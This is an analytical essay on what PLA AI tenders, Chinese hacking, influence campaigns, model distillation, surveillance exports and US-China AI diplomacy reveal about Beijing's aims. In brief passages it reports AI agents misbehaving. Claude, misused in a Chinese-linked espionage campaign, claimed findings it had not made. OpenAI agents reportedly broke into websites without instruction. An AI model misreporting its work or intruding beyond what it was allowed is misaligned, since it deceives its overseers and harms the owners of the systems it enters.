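CSET's *Harnessed Lightning*, published in 2021, examined nearly 350 AI contracts from 2020. It found that the PLA was developing undersea vehicles and sensors, an area the United States had long led, and buying systems to jam American radars and networks. CSET estimated that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* still cited this figure in December 2026, although military AI has changed greatly since the estimate was made.

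McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) carried out a much larger study, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, for which they collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA had awarded in 2023 and 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select the notices, and checked some of the results by hand. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totalled $535.5 million. At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organisations, and McFaul and colleagues looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more.

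State-owned arms makers still received most of the money, about 63 per cent of the disclosed value that went to these 338 organisations. China Electronics Technology Group alone won 90 contracts. "Nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not report state ownership, made up nearly three-quarters of the 338. They won the most contracts, 764, but only about 26 per cent of the value. Their average contract was worth about $170,000, compared with $747,000 for a state-owned company. The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 per cent, although McFaul and colleagues give it as 16.

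The published contracts amount to less than a thousandth of China's military spending, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put at $336 billion in 2025. By comparison, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each in mid-2025. These figures do not show that the PLA spends less on AI than the Pentagon does, because the Chinese contract total leaves out secret contracts and more than a quarter of the public notices gave no price. Analysts are therefore judging a large effort from a small and probably unrepresentative part of it.

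After studying the PLA's purchases, Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 of its requests for proposals from the same two years. Many concerned operations at sea, including software to recognise submarines by their sound, help torpedoes home in on targets, track ships with several kinds of sensor at once, and predict the temperature layers that bend sonar signals. Other requests involved working out satellites' orbits and orientation, jamming communications, or controlling more than 80 aircraft or drones at distances of over 200 miles.

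The PLA also wanted tools for what it calls the cognitive domain, meaning people's perceptions and decisions. One request was for a system to make deepfakes, or realistic fake videos and audio, from a library of material in at least ten languages. Another was for a tool to map online communities and predict how messages would spread through them. Some of these tools were for use inside China. One unit wanted portable deepfake equipment for Tibet, and another wanted software to search phones for signs of gambling.

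### From a tender to a judgement of purpose

Inferring China's aims from a contract notice takes several steps, and each one can fail. For example, iFlytek Digital, a company known for speech recognition, has a contract for "a certain auxiliary decision-support system". An analyst must first decide whether the system involves AI, which is likely given the supplier. But the analyst cannot tell from the notice's title which decisions the system would support. It might help a commander choose targets or a staff officer plan deliveries.

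Chin's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* describes a contract with a clearer purpose. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won it to develop a maritime "kill web", a network that would let many different sensors send target data to many different weapons. An analyst can reasonably infer that the PLA wants to use it to attack ships, probably including American ones, since the United States has the strongest navy likely to fight China. But China would want to sink American ships whether it were invading Taiwan or defending its own coast, so even this unusually explicit contract does not show which war the PLA has in mind.

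The supplier then has to make the system work, and the PLA has to issue it to units. Probasco and colleagues think many of the requests were for prototypes, since the budgets were small and the PLA often wanted results within three to six months. They could not find out how many of these projects succeeded.

Modest doubts at each step compound. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst is 90 per cent sure that a notice involves AI, 60 per cent sure that the system would help direct attacks, 50 per cent sure that the supplier can make it work and 40 per cent sure that the PLA will then adopt it. If each figure assumes that the earlier steps went as expected, the chance that the notice leads to a working AI system that helps the PLA direct attacks is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4, or about 11 per cent. From a hundred such notices, the analyst would still expect about 11 working systems, but could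 not tell which ones. The records are therefore better evidence of the PLA's general direction than of any particular capability.

Secrecy, however, may have led Probasco and colleagues to understate both the scale of the effort and how much of it involves attack. They found no requests for major weapons systems among the 9,000, and the most sensitive projects are the least likely to appear in public. In other ways, their study may overstate the military content. They assumed that ocean-monitoring systems had a military or security use because the PLA was the buyer, although similar data also helps ships avoid storms. They included doubtful cyber and space projects, and excluded medical systems from the start. In the space requests, the Chinese word 目标 can mean either a target or an object that a sensor is tracking. Other researchers cannot easily check these judgements because the original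 notices are no longer online.

Chinese arms makers also exaggerate what their AI can do. The Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), its annual report to Congress, examined AI features that these companies had advertised in 2024. It judged the features either aspirational or modest, and found that the unmanned systems generally still needed people to pilot them, choose fixed targets in advance or provide a lot of other guidance. American analysts who took the advertising literally would repeat the mistake that CSET found among Chinese authors who relied on inflated projections of American AI.

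### Commercial models in the PLA

Since 2025 the PLA has also taken up general-purpose models that anyone can download. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found tenders, mostly won by private companies, for tools based on DeepSeek's models, and reported that some trials had begun. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that the PLA wanted models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) says the intended uses include "intelligent attack" exercises on practice networks, but also software development, medical records and advice to doctors.

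These findings provide little evidence about the companies' purposes. DeepSeek cannot stop the PLA, or anyone else, from using a model it has already released. Baptista (2026) reports in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* that these researchers used models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. Few people would take this as evidence that the two companies want to help the PLA.

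Direct contact between the PLA and an AI company is more informative. The House committees also reported that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. What they discussed is unknown, so the visits could have been sales meetings or something closer to joint work.

The PLA's demand for advanced American chips is a better reason for foreign concern. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick cite PLA tenders requesting these chips to argue for tighter export controls. The PLA may be changing suppliers, though. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation said in a Reuters investigation carried by BusinessWorld that the PLA was making more use of contractors who claimed to use only Chinese hardware. Reuters could not confirm this, and contractors have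 a reason to make that claim even if it is false, because Beijing has been pressing companies to buy Chinese technology.

### Military-civil fusion in practice

The idea behind military-civil fusion goes back to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged arms makers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi made it a national strategy in 2015. The policy was meant to help the PLA use civilian technology and to bring competition to the inefficient state-owned arms industry. Chinese officials now use the term less often in public, though their aims seem much the same.

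Conferences, research funds and industrial parks bring companies into contact with the PLA. A company can then register as a supplier and bid for small contracts. If it succeeds, it may receive subsidies and invitations to bid for secret contracts. Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker, has gone much further than most. A former senior designer at a state aircraft institute founded it in 2016, and it soon received large investments from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi. It sold the PLA's Rocket Force a combat drone that has flown reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. Tengden is hardly independent of the state, given its provincial government investors, but McFaul and colleagues count it as a nontraditional vendor because it does not report state ownership.

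American politicians have sometimes described the policy as total. In January 2020 Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, said that Chinese companies and researchers must by law share technology with the military. Herman goes further, claiming that their work automatically belongs to the PLA. The purchasing records count against his claim, since the PLA would not need to advertise for bids and pay 1,560 suppliers for technology it already owned. The policy also works less smoothly than either man suggests. Many tenders exclude companies less than three years old, and state-owned firms are still protected from competition for major weapons.

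Still, military-civil fusion is happening in practice. Of the 51 universities that won at least two contracts, 22 were rated medium or low risk in an Australian guide to Chinese universities' defence links or were missing from it. A foreign scientist could therefore check a partner carefully and still end up helping the PLA. The effect of the policy itself is less clear. Most of the nontraditional vendors date from after 2010, when China's whole technology industry was growing fast, and McFaul and colleagues do not claim that fusion caused the vendors' success.

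The existence of China's policy of combining civilian and military research is poor evidence of hostility. Under Hu Jintao, Chinese officials studied how the United States and other countries did the same, and the Pentagon buys from start-ups through its Defense Innovation Unit. But American companies can refuse the Pentagon and take it to court, so the PLA has greater reach into civilian industry.

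### Which programmes are diagnostic

The PLA would want most of these systems for a war over Taiwan. But armed forces buy similar equipment for many other reasons, and the Pentagon has programmes that closely resemble the Chinese ones.

| What the PLA wants | Possible use in a war over Taiwan | American counterpart | Value as evidence of hostile aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software to find ships and submarines | Keep the US Navy away from the island | Undersea surveillance networks; anti-ship missiles with AI | Weak, because a coastal defence needs it too |
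| Decision software that matches weapons to targets | Speed up missile strikes | Maven Smart System, which helps to identify targets | Very weak |
| Large groups of cheap drones | Overwhelm air defences | Replicator, a programme launched in 2023 to field thousands of drones | Weak |
| Software to track satellites | Blind American forces | Space surveillance and satellite jammers | Weak |
| Deepfakes and profiles of target groups | Undermine Taiwan's will to resist | Deepfake tools that US Special Operations Command has sought | Moderate if China uses them against democracies in peacetime |
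| Network maintenance, translation and base security | General support | Similar systems | Almost none |

The United States developed some of its programmes with China in mind. Pentagon officials said Replicator was meant to offset China's advantage in numbers. In 2014, three years before Xi's congress speech on intelligentisation, the Pentagon announced a strategy for keeping the US military lead through technologies including autonomous systems. Chinese strategists studied it closely, and the order of events supports the view that the PLA was partly reacting to the United States. However, the Communist leadership has wanted control of Taiwan since 1949, so American AI cannot explain the PLA's aims there.

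Evidence of plans for an invasion would distinguish the positions better. A China that only feared attack would need sensors and missiles to keep American ships away, but would have little use for AI that chose landing beaches, coordinated hundreds of landing craft or supplied troops ashore. Probasco and colleagues describe no such system. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because they left most autonomous vehicles for later studies and the PLA would have good reason to keep landing plans secret. Even if researchers found such a system, it would be evidence of a plan for Taiwan, not of hostility towards the West in general.

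To support Herman's claim, analysts would need to find systems meant to weaken democracies uninvolved in the dispute over Taiwan. The deepfake library in ten or more languages comes closest. An army might want it for deception in wartime, but peacetime use against distant countries would be much harder to explain as defence. The requests alone do not show how the PLA would use it. A request for a "global" system to analyse the underwater environment may also be a sign of wider ambition. The system could help Chinese submarines operate far from home, but oceanographers also study the whole ocean, and the US Navy has done so for decades.

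### The threat-based and defensive readings

The Department of War gives an authoritative version of the threat-based reading. It reports that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027, and that the PLA is a key part of China's ambition to displace the United States as the world's most powerful nation. In *Latest Pentagon Report*, Erickson (2026) stresses that the PLA has kept advancing towards its 2027 deadline despite purges of senior officers and investigations across the arms industry. On this reading, AI is one part of China's long preparation for a war over Taiwan, and American reassurance would do little to stop that preparation.

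China does have a 2027 deadline, but it is for military readiness. Bill Burns, a former director of the CIA, said Xi had told the PLA to be ready by that year, the centenary of its founding. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026) reports that American intelligence agencies judged in March 2026 that China's leaders did not then plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification. This fits Scobell and He's view that Beijing would rather win the island by pressure than by invasion, though Taiwan would have reason to fear either.

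The argument that China's programmes are defensive rests on geography and military spending. CBS News notes that American forces are permanently based near China, in countries such as Japan and South Korea, whereas Chinese forces have appeared near the United States only occasionally, mostly off Alaska. The United States spent $954 billion on its armed forces in 2025, nearly three times China's total. But the Long Term Strategy Group, a consultancy, estimates that China spent slightly more than the United States on equipment in 2024, $158 billion against $152 billion. Critics dispute how it converted Chinese prices, and Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute accuses it of exaggerating the threat. Chinese leaders may see software that finds American submarines as an overdue response to a stronger power close to their coast.

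This reading is plausible for much of what the PLA buys, but it is harder to apply to Taiwan. The island does not threaten to attack China, and American ships would most likely fight there to stop an attack on it. China's leaders may sincerely regard taking the island as self-defence, since they consider it Chinese territory, but its people would experience it as conquest. Because the dispute over Taiwan would remain even if both sides understood each other perfectly, the AI programmes best fit bounded strategic rivalry, made worse by a security dilemma.

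The AI evidence gives less support to the Pentagon's claim that China has a wider ambition. In the preface to its report, the Pentagon says China's military currently focuses on the island chain from Japan to the Malay Peninsula. It adds that it is "logical" for China's military power to grow towards worldwide reach as the country becomes richer, and cites Beijing's aim of building a world-class force. Part of this reasoning infers China's future aims from its future capabilities, a habit that Scobell and He criticise. The forecast may still be right, since the United States and Britain both expanded their navies' reach as they grew rich.

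The same preface also says that Washington does not want to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate" China. *A self-defeating China report from the Pentagon* (Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao, 2025), a commentary in China Daily, mocked the report for mixing alarm with reassurance. Chinese officials who wonder which message to believe have much the same problem as Americans who compare Xi's speeches with the PLA's tenders.

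## Conduct abroad: cyber operations, technology transfer and diplomacy

Unlike speeches and tenders, which concern what China might do, its hacking, exports and diplomacy are things it has already done. But conduct is evidence of the leadership's aims only if the leadership ordered it or knowingly let it continue. Companies, contractors and individuals do much of what Western governments object to, and the public evidence often falls well short of identifying an official who ordered it.

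### Spying and sabotage

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of its model, Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group of hackers used Claude to break into other organisations' networks. The company had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic: China-Linked Hackers Used AI to Automate Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). The hackers had about 30 targets in government, finance, technology and chemicals, and left 80 to 90 per cent of the work to the model. People still chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a few intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported finding things it had not found.

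Anthropic could see the hackers' accounts and instructions, so its judgement deserves some weight, but it published little that outsiders could check. Even a correct attribution can leave the chain of command unclear. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. The prosecutors said the firm sometimes worked to order for China's security agencies, and sometimes broke into email accounts on its own initiative and then tried to sell the agencies what it found. People might call either arrangement "state-sponsored", but only the work done to order shows what the state set out to get.

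China's government denies sponsoring hackers and accuses the United States of worse. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said that the US National Security Agency had broken into the centre that keeps China's official time. Snowden's disclosures make such accusations fairly easy to believe. Nearly every large state spies, so AI-assisted spying is very weak evidence that China is unusually hostile. The Anthropic case is better evidence of how quickly Chinese hackers adopt new tools.

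Preparations for sabotage are stronger evidence of hostile intent. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of American energy, water, transport and communications companies, in some cases at least five years earlier. They thought the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, because its choice of targets made little sense for espionage. Beijing calls Volt Typhoon an invention of American intelligence. But The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva and linked them to American support for Taiwan.

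If that report is right, the intrusions fit bounded strategic rivalry, since China was threatening harm inside the United States to keep it out of one particular war. Nobody has shown that the group used AI. But models that find software flaws quickly would reduce the effort such operations take, and China could then carry out many more of them. If Chinese hackers used AI to prepare sabotage in democracies that would have no part in a war over Taiwan, that would be much stronger evidence of general hostility.

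### Influence campaigns

Microsoft reported in 2024 that a group linked to the Chinese state had posted audio, probably AI-generated, during Taiwan's presidential election that January. In the recording, the businessman Terry Gou, who had already withdrawn from the race, seemed to endorse another candidate. Microsoft said it had not previously seen a state-backed group use AI-generated material to try to influence a foreign election. YouTube quickly removed the recording, and the candidate Beijing most disliked won.

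A later case has a closer link to the Chinese state. OpenAI said in February 2026 that a ChatGPT user connected with Chinese law enforcement had used it to edit reports on covert campaigns to intimidate dissidents abroad. The user had also asked for a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister in October 2025, but ChatGPT refused. This evidence is unusually direct because the user was describing the work to a chatbot with no foreign audience in mind, though it depends on OpenAI's interpretation of a single user's account.

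The role of Chinese companies is harder to judge. In August 2025 Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University described leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese firm with ties to the state. According to the documents, GoLaxy had used AI to run propaganda in Hong Kong and Taiwan and had compiled profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied this. A company hoping to sell influence campaigns to the government would collect such profiles as samples of its work, so they are weak evidence that Beijing had planned a campaign against Congress.

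Most of these targets are people the Party treats as enemies or places it is in dispute with, but other Chinese networks have been less selective. In 2023 Meta traced a sprawling campaign known as Spamouflage to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. The campaign's accounts later posed as American voters who disliked both parties, though hardly any real users responded. Beijing says it does not interfere in other countries' politics, but this is not credible given how many separate companies have found such networks.

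The United States has also used covert propaganda. Reuters reported in 2024 that the CIA had used fake online identities from 2019 to spread damaging stories about Xi's government on Chinese social media. It also found that the American military had secretly disparaged Chinese vaccines in the Philippines during the pandemic. So covert propaganda alone does not show that a state wants to remake other societies. The Chinese campaigns are moderate evidence that Beijing wants to weaken its critics and make democratic politics more bitter when this takes little effort, and they are consistent with either kind of strategic rivalry.

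### Distillation and trade secrets

American officials now complain about copying at least as much as about hacking. On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency said that Chinese developers had extracted abilities from leading American models through "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities", DT Next reported. In February, Anthropic had said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

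Developers everywhere use distillation to make small models from their own large ones. Beijing relies on this point when it calls the charges "unfounded accusations" and says that Washington wants a monopoly. But Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in DT Next, notes that the agencies specifically accused Chinese firms of using unauthorised access to extract abilities that the American companies had restricted. Lee says the allegations are still contested. If they are true, China's general defence of distillation does not answer them.

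The agencies blamed developers, not the Chinese government. The companies did not need an order, because copying is much cheaper than research and they are short of chips. Anthropic's account does show indirect state influence, since some of the requests it traced to DeepSeek asked Claude for harmless answers to questions about dissidents and Party leaders, presumably so that DeepSeek's own model could satisfy Chinese censors. Beijing could probably stop much of the copying but has not. However, a government with any of the four kinds of intent would tolerate it, just as the young United States welcomed mechanics who brought Britain's textile secrets.

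Individuals who steal technology often have mixed motives. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets and of economic espionage, meaning theft intended to benefit a foreign government. Ding had founded a company in China and applied to a talent programme sponsored by the Shanghai government, promising to help bring the country's computing infrastructure up to international standards. Beijing did not need to recruit Ding, because the state already rewarded people who brought useful knowledge home and did little to check how they had obtained it.

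Such programmes show that China badly wants foreign technology, a goal stated openly in the 2017 plan, but they are poor evidence of what it would do with that technology. Lee concludes from the dispute over distillation that Washington, after years of restricting AI chips, may also have to treat the outputs of the best American models as technology transfer.

### Surveillance for sale

Chinese surveillance exports come closest to what Herman fears, which is that everyone else will eventually be treated like people in Xinjiang. In 2019, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment counted 63 countries that used AI surveillance technology from Chinese companies. Huawei alone supplied at least 50 countries, while American companies supplied 32. Just over half of the advanced democracies in Feldstein's index used some kind of AI surveillance, so using it does not make a government authoritarian.

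Which countries buy Chinese facial recognition is more worrying than how many do. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), Martin Beraja and three other economists found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy it from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They found no similar bias in American AI exports, or in Chinese exports of other advanced technologies. Purchases of Chinese facial recognition by autocracies and weak democracies also tended to coincide with a decline in the quality of their political institutions.

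The study cannot show whether Beijing seeks out such customers. Rulers who face protests want surveillance equipment, and Chinese firms sell it well, partly because they developed it for China's own police. Western firms may turn down the same customers for fear of scandal or sanctions. Beijing describes the sales as ordinary commerce that helps other countries fight crime, and some of the sales clearly do.

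The Chinese state's role is easier to see in projects it funds. Ecuador built its national police camera network with Chinese loans, using equipment from Huawei and a Chinese state-owned company. China also trains foreign police officers directly. In September 2024 its minister of public security, Wang Xiaohong, said it would train 3,000 over the following year. These are deliberate acts of government, and they help friendly rulers stay in power.

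Wanting to protect friendly autocrats is different from wanting to convert democracies. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss argued in 2019 that China was making the world safer for autocracy without trying to export its own system. The exports fit this argument well, since China sells to both democracies and dictatorships and does not ask its customers to adopt one-party rule. People living under the dictatorships may still be worse off. Herman's view would have much stronger support if there were evidence that China gave better terms to elected governments that agreed to suppress their opponents.

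### Western AI as a threat to the Party

Chinese officials believe that they are the ones under attack. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, made this case on 13 September 2026 in a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) calls his article one of the clearest accounts so far of how China sees the dangers of AI. Chen's greatest concern was that "hostile forces" would use deepfakes, chatbots and fake accounts to spread political rumours and divide Chinese society. He also warned that foreign intelligence agencies could use AI to gather and sort state secrets, trade secrets and personal data.

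Chen's fears closely resemble Western complaints about China, and the PLA's requests for deepfake tools suggest that China is preparing to use the same methods that Chen says others will use against it. Each side may be acquiring these tools partly because it expects the other to use them, as in a security dilemma.

Chen also saw an economic threat, writing that countries with a lead in AI might invoke national security to control technology, monopolise standards and build closed systems. He called AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers", in Cowhig's English translation (*2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, 2026), and proposed self-reliance and the mobilisation of national resources in response. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presented the article more mildly to foreigners, as a call for healthy and orderly development.

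The article seems to express a real fear, although a minister of state security has professional reasons to find hostile forces everywhere, and his ministry gains money and authority when the leadership agrees with him. VandeHei concludes that Beijing worries most about AI turning against the regime, and much less about lost office jobs or machines that escape control. Washington could not remove this fear, just as it could not remove the Party's fear of a free press, because it could hardly promise that American chatbots would never give Chinese users an honest account of the Tiananmen massacre.

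### The nuclear statement and the 2026 summits

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this, so neither can easily deny it. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a broader set of principles for military AI that about 60 countries, including the United States, accepted at a conference in Seoul.

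China gave up very little in Lima. No Chinese leader would want to let a machine start a nuclear war, and the Party has always been anxious to keep that power for itself. The statement did not restrict AI in early warning or in advice to a president, although a false alarm from such a system could be just as dangerous. It also included no way to check compliance. Still, China had suspended nuclear arms control talks that July over American weapons sales to Taiwan, so even a short statement was a small departure.

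Trump and Xi went further on AI in 2026, at least in public. Before their Washington summit in September, the two countries' trade negotiators discussed AI in exchanges that Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid and constructive. The leaders then agreed to a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The two governments' accounts of the Washington summit agree closely, but their accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ much more.

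| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (September) | Agreed, with the next exchange by November | Agreed, with the next round in November |
| Channel for AI incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Calling the technology "super intelligence" (September) | Agreed | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| Human control (November) | No major military operation without a person involved | AI should always remain under human control |
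| "Joint guardrails" on AI (November) | Agreed, according to Trump | No mention |

The September wording comes from the White House fact sheet, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and from Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the foreign ministry politely avoiding the issue of the name. On the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety but does not mention a military promise. Treasury Secretary Bessent announced that promise the next day. Trump announced the guardrails the same day without giving details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

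China's silence about the military promise could mean that Xi never made it in the form Bessent described, or that Beijing did not want to publicise it. Either way, Beijing has not committed itself before its own officials or public, which makes the promise easier to break. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the promise would work. A commander could be involved in a decision without having much control over it, for example by approving a list of 500 targets in a minute.

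The incident channel has also required little commitment so far, though it could become valuable. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports a warning from the researcher Christopher LaRoche about AI agents that break into foreign infrastructure without being told to. OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal. If agents did the same to a Chinese power grid, Washington would need a quick way to convince Beijing that it was not under attack. The two governments had not defined an "incident" before the Shenzhen meeting, and it was unclear who would answer on either side.

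Experience gives some reason for doubt. According to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. China was treating communication as a favour it could withdraw to show displeasure, and did so just when a misunderstanding was most likely. American and Chinese defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss better arrangements. If China kept an AI channel open through the next quarrel over Taiwan, that would be a modest but credible signal of its intentions, because it would be giving up a familiar way to apply pressure.

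The Trump administration has conceded no more than Beijing. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, it tightened its chip controls. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes analysts who expect Beijing to answer further restrictions in kind, and who doubt that Trump can deliver what he promises now that his party has lost Congress. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes similar doubts among the Chinese experts who spoke to the visiting group. Many were willing to cooperate but did not trust Washington to honour an agreement.

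Some of them proposed forms of cooperation that would require little trust: an international standard for testing advanced models, like those of the UN's nuclear agency, and a common vocabulary for reporting accidents. They cited the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies adopted rules to avoid collisions while remaining enemies. Shared tests would reveal more about China's intentions than shared principles, because a laboratory with something to hide would have to refuse the tests or risk exposure. A full arms control treaty is a more distant prospect. Before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times quoted Kyle Chan of Brookings as calling one "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

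### A cooperation organisation without the West

China has put more work into institutions it can lead. In October 2023 it published a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for every country to have an equal right to develop AI and opposed exclusive blocs and technological barriers. In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions, first an American one on safe AI, which China co-sponsored, and then a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology, which the United States co-sponsored.

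The most substantial result is the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Brazil, Pakistan and Serbia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, but no major Western democracy did. The organisation will be based in Shanghai. Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years.

Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues set out two readings of the organisation. It may be an attempt to set standards and make poorer countries dependent on Chinese technology before the UN can reach agreement. Or it may complement the UN, since it offers training and access to computing power much as the secretary-general, António Guterres, has proposed. Graylin thinks the first reading correctly describes China's motives, and the second what the organisation will do. Members could soon test this by seeing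 whether China lets them use its programmes with American models as well as Chinese ones.

Five thousand training places and some new offices cost little for a country of China's size, and they bring it customers and diplomatic support. A government that wanted influence would do all this, but so would one that sincerely wanted poorer countries to benefit, which is how Western governments describe their own aid. China's preference for leading its own organisation is therefore some evidence of strategic rivalry but almost no evidence of inherent hostility.

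China's absence from an international agreement can also be misleading evidence of its intent. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. China did not sign, and neither did the United States, Google or Meta. Almost every other country was missing too, so China's absence is almost no evidence of hostility. In February 2025, at an earlier summit in Paris, China signed a declaration on inclusive AI that the United States and Britain refused to sign. Signing was weak evidence of friendliness, because the declaration required so little.

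### Safety rules at home

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, and the rules burden its companies. Public chatbots must undergo security assessments, and since September 2025 AI-generated text, images and video have had to carry labels. A government that put winning an AI race above everything else would be reluctant to impose these requirements on its own developers.

But the Party gets something valuable in return. People close to China's regulators told Graylin and colleagues that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Laboratories mostly treat it as a legal obligation and give little attention to the risk that AI could help someone build a biological weapon or escape human control. Rules that protect the Party from embarrassment show how much it values its own power, not that it would restrain AI for anyone else's benefit.

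This may be changing. At the Shanghai conference, Paul Triolo, who had helped translate the 2017 plan, found a growing network of institutes that test advanced models for the kinds of dangers that concern Western researchers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds large models and has developed tools to evaluate other developers' models. Another group, in Beijing, studies catastrophic risks and publishes tests for them. But there is little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model.

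If Beijing gave such a laboratory the power to delay an Alibaba or DeepSeek model that might help someone make a weapon, that would be much better evidence of concern about shared dangers than rules on content. The Party would gain no extra control over political speech, and Chinese companies would lose time against American rivals. Several Chinese developers told Graylin that they would do more safety testing if Washington let them buy more chips. This may be partly true, but they would want the chips anyway.

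### Open models and the new export controls

Chinese companies have given away their best models more freely than most American companies have. VandeHei reports that five of the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, come from Chinese firms. A company that releases a model this way gives up revenue and control. Western organisations have benefited from these releases. For example, when Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, suffered an intrusion involving an OpenAI system in July 2026, it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to defend itself after an American model had refused to help.

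Open release is a less costly signal for a company that is behind than for the leader, because it wins users who would not have paid a little-known Chinese firm and lets outside programmers improve its work for free. The heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that they chose openness for commercial reasons and that the government had not pressed them to close their models. Kristy Loke, another contributor, gives the state a larger role and sees openness as Xi's strategy to win friends abroad and escape American containment. On either account, open release is modest evidence against the idea that China always puts control and military advantage first, because the PLA's likely opponents can download the models too.

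Beijing may be reconsidering how much access foreigners should have to Chinese AI. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July 2026 that officials had discussed limiting foreign access to China's most capable models. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), companies would need permission to deploy restricted models overseas, but could still serve foreigners through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology that is already public and make licences easier to get for open-source exports. ChinaTalk reports that until a final list takes effect, exporters of technologies on the draft list must register in advance.

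The ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse. They could do that, but they could also keep valuable technology from rivals or give Beijing something to trade for American chips. The controls are somewhat hypocritical, since only a month earlier Chen had condemned countries that use national security to restrict technology. But most countries that lead in a sensitive technology eventually restrict it, and China's controls resemble an American rule of January 2025 that would have controlled exports of the most powerful closed models while exempting open ones. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025.

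How officials grant licences will be more informative than the list. If they blocked all exports of models with dangerous biological or hacking capabilities, even to friendly governments, they would be giving up sales and influence to reduce a shared risk. If they approved exports of the same models to Russia but not to Japan, they would be using the controls against a rival. If they relaxed the controls after Washington eased its own, they would have been using them to bargain.
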